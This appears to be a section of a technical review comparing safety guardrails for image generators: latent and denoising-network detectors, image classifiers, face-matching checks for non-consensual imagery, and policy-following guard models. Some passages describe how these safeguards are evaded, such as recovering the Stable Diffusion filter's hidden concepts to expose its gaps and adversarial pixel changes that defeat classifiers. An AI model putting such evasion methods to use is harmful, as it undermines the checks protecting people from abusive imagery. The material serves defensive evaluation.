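The team compared InGuard with what it calls an outer guardrail, made up of the mE5 prompt classifier and a ConvNeXt-Base classifier for finished pictures. Both systems ran on 10,000 prompts from RevGen, the team's own test set. The safety rate is the share of all requests that ended in a safe picture or a refusal. Benign disturbance is the share of requests that the system refused or visibly changed, out of those where the prompt was harmless and the unguarded model drew a safe picture.

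| Model | Safety rate, no guardrail | Safety rate, outer | Safety rate, InGuard | Disturbance, outer | Disturbance, InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 50.97% | 98.18% | 98.23% | 9.93% | 2.63% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.66% | 98.76% | 98.78% | 10.63% | 4.52% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.26% | 97.90% | 97.90% | 9.33% | 3.51% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 56.72% | 97.02% | 98.59% | 10.05% | 2.81% |
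| InternVL-U | 48.24% | 97.86% | 98.15% | 9.45% | 3.14% |

The two systems are nearly equal on safety except on FLUX.2. The safety rate means little without the disturbance column, because a system that refused every request would score 100% on safety. InGuard is clearly better on disturbance.

Some of the improvement comes from InGuard repairing some flagged prompts instead of refusing them. The outer guardrail refuses any prompt with a sexual grade of 3 or more, whereas InGuard sends grades 3 and 4 to repair. If the classifier gives a harmless prompt a 3 by mistake, the outer guardrail refuses it, but InGuard may still return nearly the same picture as it would have without the mistake. An outer guardrail with a repair step might close part of the gap. *InGuard* compares only complete systems, each at its own thresholds, so it can't show how much each component contributes.

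The disturbance figures also leave out a large group of requests. At the grades that trigger repair or blocking, InGuard's prompt classifier flagged 35% to 47% of the requests that would have produced a safe picture without a guardrail. Most of these prompts were risky according to the benchmark's labels, so they don't count as benign. A user who asked for something suggestive might still object to a refusal or an altered picture if the original would have been acceptable.

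InGuard's training and test prompts come from the same construction pipeline. The team kept prompts derived from the same source image in the same set and removed near-duplicates, which prevents direct leakage. But both sets share a way of writing prompts, and the same vision-language model labelled them, so the results are in-distribution. The team leaves robustness to adversarial rewriting for future work, so InGuard has no attack tests like those on SafeGuider and HiddenGuard.

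When the latent detector stops a request, it avoids 50% to 55.6% of that request's denoising steps. If it stopped one request in a hundred, the service would avoid about half a percent of its denoising steps overall, and it would have to run the detector on every request. For an ordinary service, the lower disturbance probably matters more than the saved computation.

### Repairing a request instead of refusing it

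InGuard's repair step, SAGE, edits the token embeddings before they reach the denoising network. It starts from a list of 34 concepts in English and Chinese and selects those that match the prompt's grades. The embeddings of the selected concepts form the columns of a matrix C, and

P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

is the projection onto the space that they span. Multiplying an embedding by I − P, where I is the identity matrix, removes the part that lies in that space.

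SAGE then looks for the tokens responsible. It replaces one token at a time, encodes the prompt again and measures how much of the averaged embedding lies outside the concept space. If replacing a token makes that amount unusually large compared with the other tokens, the token probably carried the harmful meaning. Finally, SAGE blends each token's embedding pᵢ with a cleaned version p̂ᵢ:

(1 − γᵢ)·pᵢ + γᵢ·p̂ᵢ

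The weight γᵢ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the token looks more suspicious. SAFREE, an earlier method, makes an all-or-nothing choice for each token, so a small difference in score can determine whether a word is kept.

When a flagged prompt would have produced a forbidden picture, SAGE led to a safe one 67.0% of the time on Z-Image-Turbo but only 29.9% on HunyuanImage-2.1. The rates for SAFREE on the same models were 49.2% and 21.4%. SAGE also changed fewer harmless pictures on all five models. In *InGuard*'s examples, people gain clothing, a gory scene becomes a medical one and a forbidden character turns into a different figure.

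SafeGuider repairs a prompt by deleting tokens. It ranks the tokens by how much removing each one improves the safety score, and searches through combinations, keeping the six best candidates at each stage. It looks for a version with a safety score of at least 0.8 whose end-token embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original's. On sexual prompts from outside its training sources, this removed 82% to 89% of the explicit content that an automatic nudity detector had found. In Qi and colleagues' set-up, the safety processing added about 12 seconds to a 65-second generation.

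Repair makes false alarms less disruptive and suits people who worded a request carelessly, but it fails often enough to need a check afterwards. InGuard's latent detector provides this check. SafeGuider has no such check, so any remaining explicit content reaches the user unless the operator adds an image classifier.

A successful repair may still not give the user what they wanted. Both papers mainly measure whether the harmful content is gone, so an image can pass even if it has little to do with the request. Someone who asks for Doraemon and receives another robot may not realise that a rule changed the image, whereas a refusal would at least make it clear that a rule applied.

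### Other signals from the denoising network

Several detectors classify values that the denoising network computes, without estimating the finished latent. In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduced IGD (in-generation detection), which uses the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts at step 5 of 50. They reasoned that an adversarial prompt may have a different text encoding from an explicit one, but has to steer the denoising network towards a similar picture. They trained a five-layer network on 1,400 I2P prompts and 1,400 photo captions, with no adversarial prompts. Its accuracy was 91.0% in tests with ordinary harmful prompts and 93.9% in tests with adversarial ones. IGD therefore generalised well to attacks, although pairing I2P with photo captions raises the same doubt about style as before.

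*Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) introduces Wukong, a detector that also stops early. It runs a few denoising steps and halts just before the network's last cross-attention layer, where a small transformer classifies the features. The transformer reuses two sets of that layer's trained weights, which already relate positions in the picture to words in the prompt.

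Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, took their signal from classifier-free guidance. Many diffusion models run the denoising network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerate the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. Li and colleagues subtract the network's internal activations in one run from those in the other:

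D_t = H_t(with prompt) − H_t(without prompt)

The subtraction removes what the two runs share and leaves the effect of the prompt. At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, the detector records the mean of D_t for each channel and its root mean square, which measures size regardless of sign. It passes these values to a logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each detector needed only 144 examples of the forbidden concept and 256 harmless ones, plus 200 more harmless prompts to set the threshold.

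Li and colleagues compared their method, CSTI, with six others on prompts for nudity and violence. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. In a separate test, they measured false alarms on 1,600 harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. The table shows results for five of the seven detectors on two generators.

| Detector | Recall, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Recall, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Near-miss false alarms, 1.4 | Near-miss false alarms, 3.5 Medium |
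|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 40.27% | 42.82% | 16.38% | 14.20% |
| DAG | 49.31% | 60.01% | 7.78% | 8.11% |
| Wukong | 84.18% | 77.56% | 20.38% | 18.21% |
| IGD | 90.80% | 75.92% | 15.78% | 16.24% |
| CSTI | 94.86% | 92.39% | 5.27% | 8.25% |

DAG locates harmful concepts from the cross-attention maps inside the denoising network. Apart from DAG, the detectors that use the denoising network caught about twice as many harmful prompts as Latent Guard, which supports the idea that it is easier to tell from this network what image a disguised prompt will produce. The comparison doesn't include SafeGuider, HiddenGuard or InGuard, so it is weak evidence about text-encoder detectors in general.

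CSTI's lead should be treated with some caution because its developers ran the comparison and had to adapt some rivals to generators they weren't designed for. IGD, for instance, was developed on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and its recall fell by about 15 points between the two generators in the table. The near-miss results include false alarms but not recall at the same thresholds, so a detector that rarely flags anything would look good. Still, IGD and Wukong flagged 16% to 20% of the near-miss prompts even after the researchers had adapted them with 200 examples of the same kind, which shows that low false-positive rates on photo captions don't carry over to harder prompts.

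Li and colleagues also measured time, whereas *InGuard* counts only steps. Stopping after step 15 cut the time for a blocked request by 61% to 72%. On the full version of Z-Image, a blocked request took 23 seconds instead of 62. But CSTI needs the second run without the prompt for its subtraction, and fast distilled models often omit that run.

### A new detector for each generator

A detector that uses a generator's internal values works only on the kind of values it was trained on. CLIP's embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 values, while those of T5, a second text encoder in FLUX.1, have 4,096. Even if two encoders' embeddings were the same size, they would represent meanings differently, so a classifier trained on one would give arbitrary scores on the other. Qi and colleagues could reuse SafeGuider's classifier for FLUX.1's CLIP encoder but had to retrain it for T5. On FLUX.1,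 SafeGuider missed 6.44% of the sexual prompts from I2P, slightly more than on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The lighter methods are easy to retrain. Latent Guard trained in about 30 minutes on one graphics card. HiddenGuard did nearly as well with 500 training prompts as with 5,000, and reached 94% accuracy with only ten. CSTI needs a separate detector for each combination of generator and type of harm, but each detector is tiny.

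InGuard's latent detector takes much more work. At the speeds the team reports, generating 50,000 pictures one at a time would take nearly three days on Z-Image-Turbo and about 16 days on HunyuanImage-2.1. Generating 5,000 would take a tenth as long, so the gain from distillation at that size matters. An operator also has to set new thresholds for each generator.

Changes to an existing generator could also make its detectors less reliable. If someone trains the denoising network on new pictures but leaves the text encoder alone, a detector on the text encoder would score every prompt as before, even if the model could now draw things it previously couldn't. A detector on the denoising network would receive different inputs and might respond to the change, but its old threshold might no longer be right. All of these detectors also need access to the generator's internals, so only whoever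 runs the model can install one.

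## Classifiers that read the finished image

An image classifier needs only the finished image, so an operator can keep the same classifier when switching generators and can also run it on photographs that users upload.

### Finding body parts

Early nudity detectors picked out skin-coloured regions and classified an image by the size of those regions and the distances between them (Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2022, *Leveraging Large-Scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models*). They raised false alarms on sunbathers and wrestlers, and missed pornography that showed little skin.

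notAI-tech's *NudeNet*, a free detector that many researchers use, looks for particular body parts instead. The default model in version 3.4.2 works on pictures of 320 by 320 pixels. It uses YOLOv8n, a small object-detection network that predicts the position and label of everything it finds in one pass. The 18 labels cover exposed and covered body parts as well as male and female faces. Each detection comes with a score and a box around the part, so the software can also censor those areas and leave the rest of the picture alone.

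In one of notAI-tech's examples, NudeNet detects an exposed belly with a score of 0.80 and a female face with a score of 0.79. To turn these detections into a decision, the operator has to choose which labels count and set a minimum score. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on steering generators away from unwanted content, uses a minimum of 0.6 and counts nine exposed parts, including feet, armpits and the belly. By that rule, a picture of someone barefoot on a beach would count as inappropriate. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) sets the minimum at 0.8 because NudeNet raises many false alarms at lower scores. The "NudeNet rates" reported in two papers may therefore measure different things.

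### Comparing a picture with two learned embeddings

Other classifiers build on CLIP, which has an image encoder as well as the text encoder that appeared in earlier sections. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million captioned images so that a picture and its caption would have similar embeddings. The cosine between a picture's embedding and a phrase's embedding measures how well the two match.

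Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, used CLIP to build a classifier called Q16. The name refers to a question in a standard form for documenting datasets, which asks whether any of the data might offend, threaten or upset a viewer. They started with the embeddings of two sentences, one about something positive and one about something negative. They then adjusted the two embeddings directly, without changing CLIP itself, until they separated acceptable pictures from inappropriate ones. If v is the picture's embedding, z₀ the acceptable class and z₁ the inappropriate one, the score is

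s = exp(cos(v, z₁)) / (exp(cos(v, z₀)) + exp(cos(v, z₁)))

Schramowski and colleagues took their training pictures from a psychology database that 2,716 people had rated for moral content. They used the 962 with the worst ratings and the 712 with the best. The strongest version classified 96.3% of held-out pictures correctly. Since training adjusts only two embeddings, 60 pictures were enough to exceed 90% accuracy.

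Q16 flags a very broad range of images as inappropriate. In ImageNet, a collection of 1.33 million photographs of objects and animals, it flagged 40,501 pictures. Most often these showed gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, but hundreds showed ticks and spiders. Schramowski and colleagues intended people to review the flagged pictures and advised against simply removing them. An image service that used Q16 to block pictures could block harmless ones, including pictures of spiders.

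Q16 is more useful for comparing generators. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compared Q16's safety scores for violence with GPT-4o's across various models and settings, and found a correlation of 0.943. Q16 and GPT-4o therefore rank systems in much the same way, though they could still score many individual images differently.

### The first Stable Diffusion safety checker

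When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022, the software included a safety checker that also used CLIP. Its developers learned no class embeddings from examples. They encoded 17 words and phrases and gave each one a threshold. In the code of Hugging Face's *safety checker*, a picture with embedding v is flagged if, for any concept i,

cos(v, cᵢ) − θᵢ + a > 0

where cᵢ is the concept's embedding and θᵢ its threshold. The adjustment a is normally 0. It rises to 0.01 if the picture also matches any of three "special care" concepts, which makes the check stricter. For example, the threshold for "nude" is 0.19. A picture with a similarity of 0.185 would pass, but if it also matched a special-care concept, the left side would be 0.005 and the user would get a black image.

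The developers published the embeddings but not the words behind them. Rando, Paleka and colleagues recovered the words in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) by encoding long lists of common and offensive terms and looking for matches. They found 15 of the 17 exactly, and the other two later turned up in a list in a little-known online repository. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, and the three special-care concepts described children. Because none concerned violence, the checker let gore through, even in pictures of children.

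The checker also made odd mistakes on harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues asked for a picture of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. CLIP placed pictures of Trump close to the concept "nsfw" (not safe for work). The developers said they had hidden the words to spare users explicit language, but hiding them also made it hard for anyone building on Stable Diffusion to discover that the checker ignored violence.

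The checker did not remain a standard part of the software. In *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, samulik pointed out that the version 2.1 pipeline didn't specify one, and a reply explained how to add it by hand. Alternatives now include hosted moderation services, vision-language models that can judge a picture against a written policy, and Falconsai's free classifier, a vision transformer trained on about 80,000 pictures to separate explicit from normal ones. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* calls NudeNet and Q16 "legacy detectors", although notAI-tech still considers NudeNet the best open-source option for detecting nudity.

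Leng and colleagues compared older and newer classifiers on 400 generated images that two people had labelled. The Stable Diffusion checker agreed with the human labels on 59.0% of the images, a 2023 research classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and OpenAI's moderation service on 89.2%. The comparison puts the Stable Diffusion checker at a disadvantage because the researchers' definition of unsafe included violence, hate and politics, but the result should still concern anyone who relies on that checker for general safety.

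### Scores by category in UnsafeBench

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of image classifiers. The researchers wrote 158 search terms for 11 categories from OpenAI's 2022 content policy, then used them to find real pictures in LAION-5B, a huge web collection, and generated ones on Lexica, a gallery of AI images. Three of the researchers labelled the pictures and dropped those they couldn't judge, which left 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe pictures. Many of the safe pictures are hard negatives because they came from the same searches as the unsafe ones.

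Qu and colleagues tested five conventional classifiers and three vision-language models. Three of the conventional classifiers (NudeNet, the Stable Diffusion checker and LAION's NSFW_Detector) mainly detect sexual content. The table gives F1 scores for the other five models, and a dash means that the model isn't designed for that category. MultiHeaded is the classifier that Leng and colleagues call Unsafe Diffusion.

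| Category | Q16 | MultiHeaded | LLaVA | InstructBLIP | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.533 | 0.292 | 0.210 | 0.270 | 0.423 |
| Harassment | 0.475 | – | 0.189 | 0.368 | 0.681 |
| Violence | 0.648 | 0.426 | 0.550 | 0.615 | 0.738 |
| Self-harm | 0.483 | – | 0.590 | 0.333 | 0.590 |
| Sexual | – | 0.757 | 0.780 | 0.777 | 0.847 |
| Shocking | 0.784 | 0.749 | 0.800 | 0.697 | 0.839 |
| Illegal activity | 0.571 | – | 0.519 | 0.687 | 0.780 |
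| Deception | 0.652 | – | 0.332 | 0.506 | 0.673 |
| Political | 0.482 | 0.600 | 0.266 | 0.660 | 0.780 |
| Health | 0.498 | – | 0.575 | 0.545 | 0.492 |
| Spam | – | – | 0.054 | 0.490 | 0.537 |

GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model from 2023, came first or tied for first in every category except hate and health. But it was slow and expensive, at about 50 minutes and $20 per 1,000 images, and its overall F1 ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 depending on the wording of the instructions. Newer models have since overtaken all three vision-language models in the test, so the differences between categories probably matter more now than the ranking.

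Sexual and shocking pictures were the easiest to detect, which fits the earlier point that some harms are visible in the image and others depend on context. Hateful pictures were the hardest to detect for most classifiers. Q16 missed 31% of them and flagged 17% of the safe pictures in that category. GPT-4V missed 14% but flagged 43% of the safe ones. Both missed the same 58 hateful pictures, some of which showed swastika tattoos or a well-known antisemitic caricature.

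Researchers often combine Q16 and NudeNet and treat an image as unsafe if either one flags it. The pair had an F1 of 0.665 across the categories it covers, so published safety results that rely on it contain a fair number of labelling errors.

UnsafeBench scores also depend on how the tester sets up the comparison. Google reported an F1 of 64.2% for its guard model ShieldGemma 2 on the benchmark's sexual content, whereas *KidsNanny* (2026) measured 76.68% for the same model on 1,054 pictures. Possible reasons include differences in the threshold, the instructions and the selection of pictures.

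### Real and generated pictures

Most older classifiers were trained on photographs, so they face a distribution shift if generated pictures look different. Qu and colleagues found that the generated pictures in their set were noisier and more complex than the real ones. The F1 scores in the sexual category were as follows.

| Classifier | Real pictures | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.833 | 0.727 |
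| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |

NudeNet and NSFW_Detector, which were trained on real photographs, did worse on generated pictures than on real ones, while MultiHeaded, which was trained on generated pictures, did better on them. Training data seems to explain only part of the difference, because Q16 was also trained on real photographs, yet in the shocking category its F1 was much higher on generated pictures (0.836) than on real ones (0.630). F1 also depends on the share of unsafe pictures in each group, so small gaps mean little.

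Qu and colleagues looked at the mistakes and noticed two features common in generated pictures. Some showed nudity in the style of a painting, and others combined four or nine small pictures in a grid. To test whether these features caused the errors, the team took real unsafe pictures that the classifiers had recognised and used Stable Diffusion to make them look increasingly like oil paintings. They also made versions with grids of up to four by four. After discarding any set in which the content had changed, they had 17 originals and 153 variations.

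NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16 generally recognised fewer pictures as the painting effect grew stronger or the grid got larger. The test was small, and the classifiers had been right about every original, so their accuracy could not have improved. But the decline with each increase in strength suggests that style and layout matter. For grids, one likely reason is that classifiers shrink the picture before they process it, which leaves few pixels for each part.

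The team also changed pixel values very slightly to mislead each classifier. One such method cut the accuracy of all five conventional classifiers from 100% to almost zero. LLaVA still classified 71% of the real pictures and 59% of the generated ones correctly. To do this, an attacker needs a copy of the classifier and control over the pixels it receives. The weakness therefore matters more for uploaded photographs than for pictures that a hosted system generates and checks itself.

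### Training on generated pictures

Qu and colleagues trained their own classifier, PerspectiveVision, on four-fifths of UnsafeBench. The best version is LLaVA with a LoRA adapter. Its instructions list the forbidden categories, and it outputs a verdict and the category that the image violates. The operator can change the list. To train the model to follow the list it is given, the researchers included some unsafe images whose category was missing from the list, with "safe" as the correct answer.

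On the remaining fifth of UnsafeBench, PerspectiveVision had an F1 of 0.844, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. Its lead almost disappeared on five other datasets, where it scored 0.840, while GPT-4V scored 0.830 across all six. A simpler classifier on top of CLIP scored 0.859 on UnsafeBench but only 0.771 on the other datasets. Training on generated pictures clearly helps with similar pictures. All 11 categories stayed on the list in these tests, so the scores don't measure how well PerspectiveVision follows a narrower policy.

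### Pictures from multimodal language models

The generated half of UnsafeBench comes mostly from Stable Diffusion, so it can't show how classifiers handle images from newer kinds of generator. Leng and colleagues provided some evidence in 2026 by running an NSFW detector on images from two diffusion models and five multimodal language models, then using OpenAI's moderation service to judge the images the detector let through.

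On one set of long, detailed prompts, the filter reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 61.3% to 44.3% for Janus Pro, a multimodal model, and from 28.0% to 19.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. It removed similar proportions of the two models' unsafe pictures, 28% and 32% respectively. Janus Pro users would still have received more than twice as many unsafe pictures as Stable Diffusion users, mainly because Janus Pro generated more of them before filtering. These figures don't show that its pictures are much harder to classify.

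For TokenFlow, another multimodal model, the share was 30.0% both with and without the filter. Leng and colleagues note that TokenFlow can't produce explicit imagery, so a filter for sexual content would have had few images to block. The prompts also asked for violent, hateful and disturbing scenes. The gap in coverage that Rando and colleagues found in 2022 can reappear whenever an operator relies only on a nudity detector.

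### Matching faces to find NCII

Since a nudity score can't identify NCII, a service that allows adult content also needs some sign that the picture shows a real person.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI "nudification" on the message board 4chan, used several image detectors. Falconsai's classifier checked for explicit content, a commercial service for AI generation, and a system based on Google's Gemini for celebrities. The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise nudified photographs, using 103 pairs of originals and edited versions. It classified all 42 validation pictures correctly, but if the people in the originals were clothed, it could have done so simply by detecting nudity.

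When a user uploads a photograph for editing, the system can compare it with the result. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), a technical note for the non-profit AI Forensics, proposes a two-part check. A face-recognition model such as ArcFace measures how similar the face in the output is to the face in the upload. A second detector, such as NudeNet or a CLIP-based classifier, looks for sexual content in the output. The system flags the picture only if the faces match and the content is sexual, so it would not flag an ordinary edit that keeps the person's face or an explicit picture of someone who doesn't exist.

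The method needs a threshold for facial similarity, and Bouchaud and Faddoul admit that any choice is arbitrary. A strict threshold would miss victims whose faces the generator has altered slightly, and a loose one would match strangers who look alike. They publish no error rates, so it is unclear how well the method works.

Some abusive edits would also get past the second detector. Users of AI Forensics' test demos asked for women in sexualised poses with their clothes on, which a nudity detector isn't built to recognise. An edit that hides the face would leave no face to match. The check would also flag an adult who makes an explicit picture of themselves, since a face match doesn't show whether the person consented.

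The largest gap is images made from text alone, because if a user names a celebrity and uploads nothing, there is no input face to compare. Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest adding celebrity recognition, but point out that 96% of the NCII requests to their demo, a tool for editing uploaded photographs, targeted people who weren't public figures. Celebrities may well be more common in text-to-image requests, because a generator is more likely to be able to reproduce their faces.

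### The cost of checking last

Because an image classifier runs last, each picture it blocks wastes a full generation. If all pictures take equally long to generate, the share of computation wasted equals the share of pictures blocked. A service that blocks one picture in a hundred wastes about 1% of its computation, which may be acceptable for checking what the user would see. But 73% of the requests to AI Forensics' image-editing demos were sexual. A service with similar traffic and a ban on sexual content could waste most of its computation unless a prompt filter refused many of those requests first.

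## Guard models that apply a written policy

Most of the classifiers described so far learned their categories in training, so an operator who wants to forbid something new has to collect examples and retrain the classifier. A guard model is a language or vision-language model that receives the rules as text along with the item to judge, so in principle its operator can forbid something new by adding a sentence to the policy. One example is OpenAI's prompt filter, which compares each request with the company's policy.

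### How a policy and a picture become a score

Developers usually make a guard model by instruction fine-tuning, which means training a general model on examples of the task. Each example contains a policy, a prompt or picture, and the answer the model should learn to write, which is the correct verdict and often a reason.

Suppose a company that prints cat calendars has this policy: "The picture shall not show a dog. Toy dogs are allowed." One training picture shows a cat next to a plush dog. The model has to state whether the picture violates the policy, and the target answer is "No. The only dog is a toy, which the policy allows."

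The model writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The loss for the target token y_t is

L_t = −ln p(y_t | policy, picture, earlier tokens of the answer)

and ordinary training minimises the average over all the tokens in the answer. If the model gives "No" a probability of 0.84, the loss for that token is 0.17. If it gave "No" only 0.12, the loss would be 2.12, and training would push harder to correct it.

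A reason is much longer than a verdict. With one token for the verdict and 20 for the reason, the verdict makes up less than 5% of the average, although it alone decides what happens to the picture. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVision*, therefore give each token a weight M_t and minimise

Σ M_t·L_t / Σ M_t

If the verdict had a weight of 10 and everything else had a weight of 1, the verdict would count for a third of the total. In the experiments, raising the weight improved accuracy at first, but a very high weight reduced it.

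To block or allow a picture, the operator needs only the first token of the answer. Google's guard model for images, which *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes, turns that token's probabilities into a score:

s = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

Here LL is the natural logarithm of the token's probability, and T and α are constants that the developer chooses. With T = 1 and α = 0, the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the calendar company's model gives "Yes" 0.12 and "No" 0.84, the score is 0.12/0.96 = 0.125, and the photograph passes at a threshold of 0.5. Setting T to 2 would raise the score to 0.27, and setting α to 0.1 instead would raise it to 0.19. Both changes make the model look less certain.

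If the company changes the second sentence of its policy to "Toy dogs count as dogs," the correct answer for the same photograph becomes "Yes", and the score should rise to nearly 1. A model that learned in training to allow toy dogs, without learning to read the policy, would still let the photograph through.

### Four guard models compared

In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) wrote a policy with nine categories and listed what each one forbids and permits. They collected pictures from the psychology database behind Q16 and from web searches, and labelled them all by hand. To teach the model to follow changes in the policy, they also paired unsafe pictures with a version of the policy that permitted the violated category, and changed the correct verdict to "safe". A model wrote the reasons for the verdicts after the researchers had told it the correct ones.

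Google relied more on automation. Its Imagen models generated about 10,000 pictures per policy, and Gemini 2 Flash labelled the training data. Google also searched for prompts on which the previous ShieldGemma and a larger Gemini model gave different answers, and generated borderline pictures from them. Leaving out these pictures lowered the F1 score by 2.4 points for dangerous content and 2.7 for violence. Half of the training examples require only a "Yes" or "No", and the other half also require a short reason.

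Xu and colleagues started from a web collection of 400 million pictures. A classifier picked out possibly harmful ones, and the researchers kept a picture only if four vision-language models assigned it the same category. This filter probably removed many labelling errors, but it may also have removed pictures that were hard to categorise. They wrote six question-and-answer pairs for each picture so that the model would not learn a single fixed response.

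Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4 as the company's latest safeguard model. Operators can edit the categories in its instructions, but Meta built it to moderate chatbot conversations. It classifies a picture together with the accompanying text. It is not designed to classify a picture alone, and it does not support AI-generated pictures. It is therefore a poor choice for checking a text-to-image system's output, though an operator could use it to check written requests.

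| Model | Base model | Training data | Harm categories | Result on the developer's own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard-7B | LLaVA-OneVision, 7 billion parameters | 4,571 examples, verdicts by people | 9 | Balanced accuracy 90.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Gemma 3, 4 billion | About 120,000 web pictures, plus generated ones | 3 | F1 of 85.0% to 93.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 Scout, cut down to 12 billion | About three parts text to one part text with pictures | 14, one for text only | Recall 41%, false-positive rate 9% with a single picture |
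| SafeVision-8B | InternVL2.5, 8 billion | Web pictures, labels agreed by four models | 9 | Accuracy 92.0% |

The Llama Guard figures come from Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on safe pictures and its accuracy on unsafe pictures.

The scores in the last column can't be used to rank the models, because each developer used its own pictures, policy and measure. SafeVision's accuracy fell from 92.0% on its own data to 71.4% on UnsafeBench, where GPT-4o reached 70.3%. Tests by competitors can be misleading too. Xu and colleagues report that an older, larger LlavaGuard scored exactly zero on a set of weapon pictures. A mismatch in the instructions or the labels seems a likelier explanation than the unfamiliar categories they blame, because LlavaGuard's training policy has a category for weapons.

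Like Helff and colleagues, they also tested Llama Guard 3 Vision as an image checker and got poor results. This is not surprising, because Meta's *Llama Guard 3-11B-vision Model Card* describes a model for checking prompts that combine text and images, and the text responses to them.

### Keeping the old policy after the rules change

Google tested LlavaGuard on about 500 generated pictures, with Google's own violence policy in the instructions. LlavaGuard caught every violent picture but also flagged about 240 of the roughly 340 acceptable ones, for a precision of 39.8%. It may have applied the stricter rules from its training instead of Google's. However, GPT-4o mini, which was not trained on those rules, had almost the same results, so some of the false positives probably come from what general models already treat as violent.

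Helff and colleagues tested whether their model follows a changed policy. Their policy exception score is the harmonic mean of balanced accuracy and the share of exceptions the model gets right. An exception is an unsafe picture whose category the policy now permits. LlavaGuard-7B scored 89.9%. But the correct answer to every exception is "safe", so a model that never flags anything gets them all right and scores about 67%. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 66.9% this way, catching 0.56% of the unsafe pictures. The score also leaves out the opposite case, where a new rule forbids something previously allowed.

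In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a harder test, SafeEditBench. They took unsafe pictures from LlavaGuard's test set and had an image-editing model change only the offending part, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera, which produced 62 pairs of nearly identical pictures. People then labelled every picture under five policies written by Gemini, ranging from L1, which permits all of the pictures, to L5, which bans even kissing and forbids 59% of them.

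The team then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. They compared supervised fine-tuning, described above, with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training reinforces those with the correct verdict. The table shows F1 scores, except for L1, where it shows accuracy because nothing is unsafe.

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
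|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Supervised, on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement, on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Supervised, on L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Reinforcement, on L4 | 43.2 | 19.2 | 38.6 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
| Supervised, on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement, on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

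The second row shows the largest changes, but it is the least informative because every training answer under L1 is "safe", so the model learned to give that answer whatever the policy. The rows for L4 and L5 show a milder effect. Supervised training on L4 lowered the L5 score by 12 points. Supervised training on L5 raised the L5 score by 14 points and changed the other scores by between −7 and +4. Reinforcement learning generally produced smaller losses and smaller gains.

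### Why SafeGuard-VL trains in two stages

Piao and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning makes a model imitate answers it would not have written itself, which distorts what it already knew. Their main example is QwenGuard-7B, which was trained on LlavaGuard's data. It scored 84.6 on LlavaGuard's own test but only 43.6 on UnsafeBench, where the model had scored 41.7 before this training. Its average on four general tests of visual understanding fell from 56.9 to 36.0. When the researchers asked it a multiple-choice question about how many cars were approaching in a picture, it wrote a safety assessment instead. With reinforcement learning on the same data, the model scored 71.8 on LlavaGuard's test, 62.4 on UnsafeBench and 57.0 on the general tests.

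Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that a model already sometimes gives, and general models tend to describe harmful pictures vaguely. The full version of SafeGuard-VL, the team's guard model, therefore starts with supervised training on descriptions instead of verdicts. Qwen2.5-VL captioned about 100,000 pictures, and a more permissive model added the harmful details that the captions had left out. In the second stage, which uses reinforcement learning, SafeGuard-VL receives a picture and a policy, writes several answers, and gets a reward for each correct verdict.

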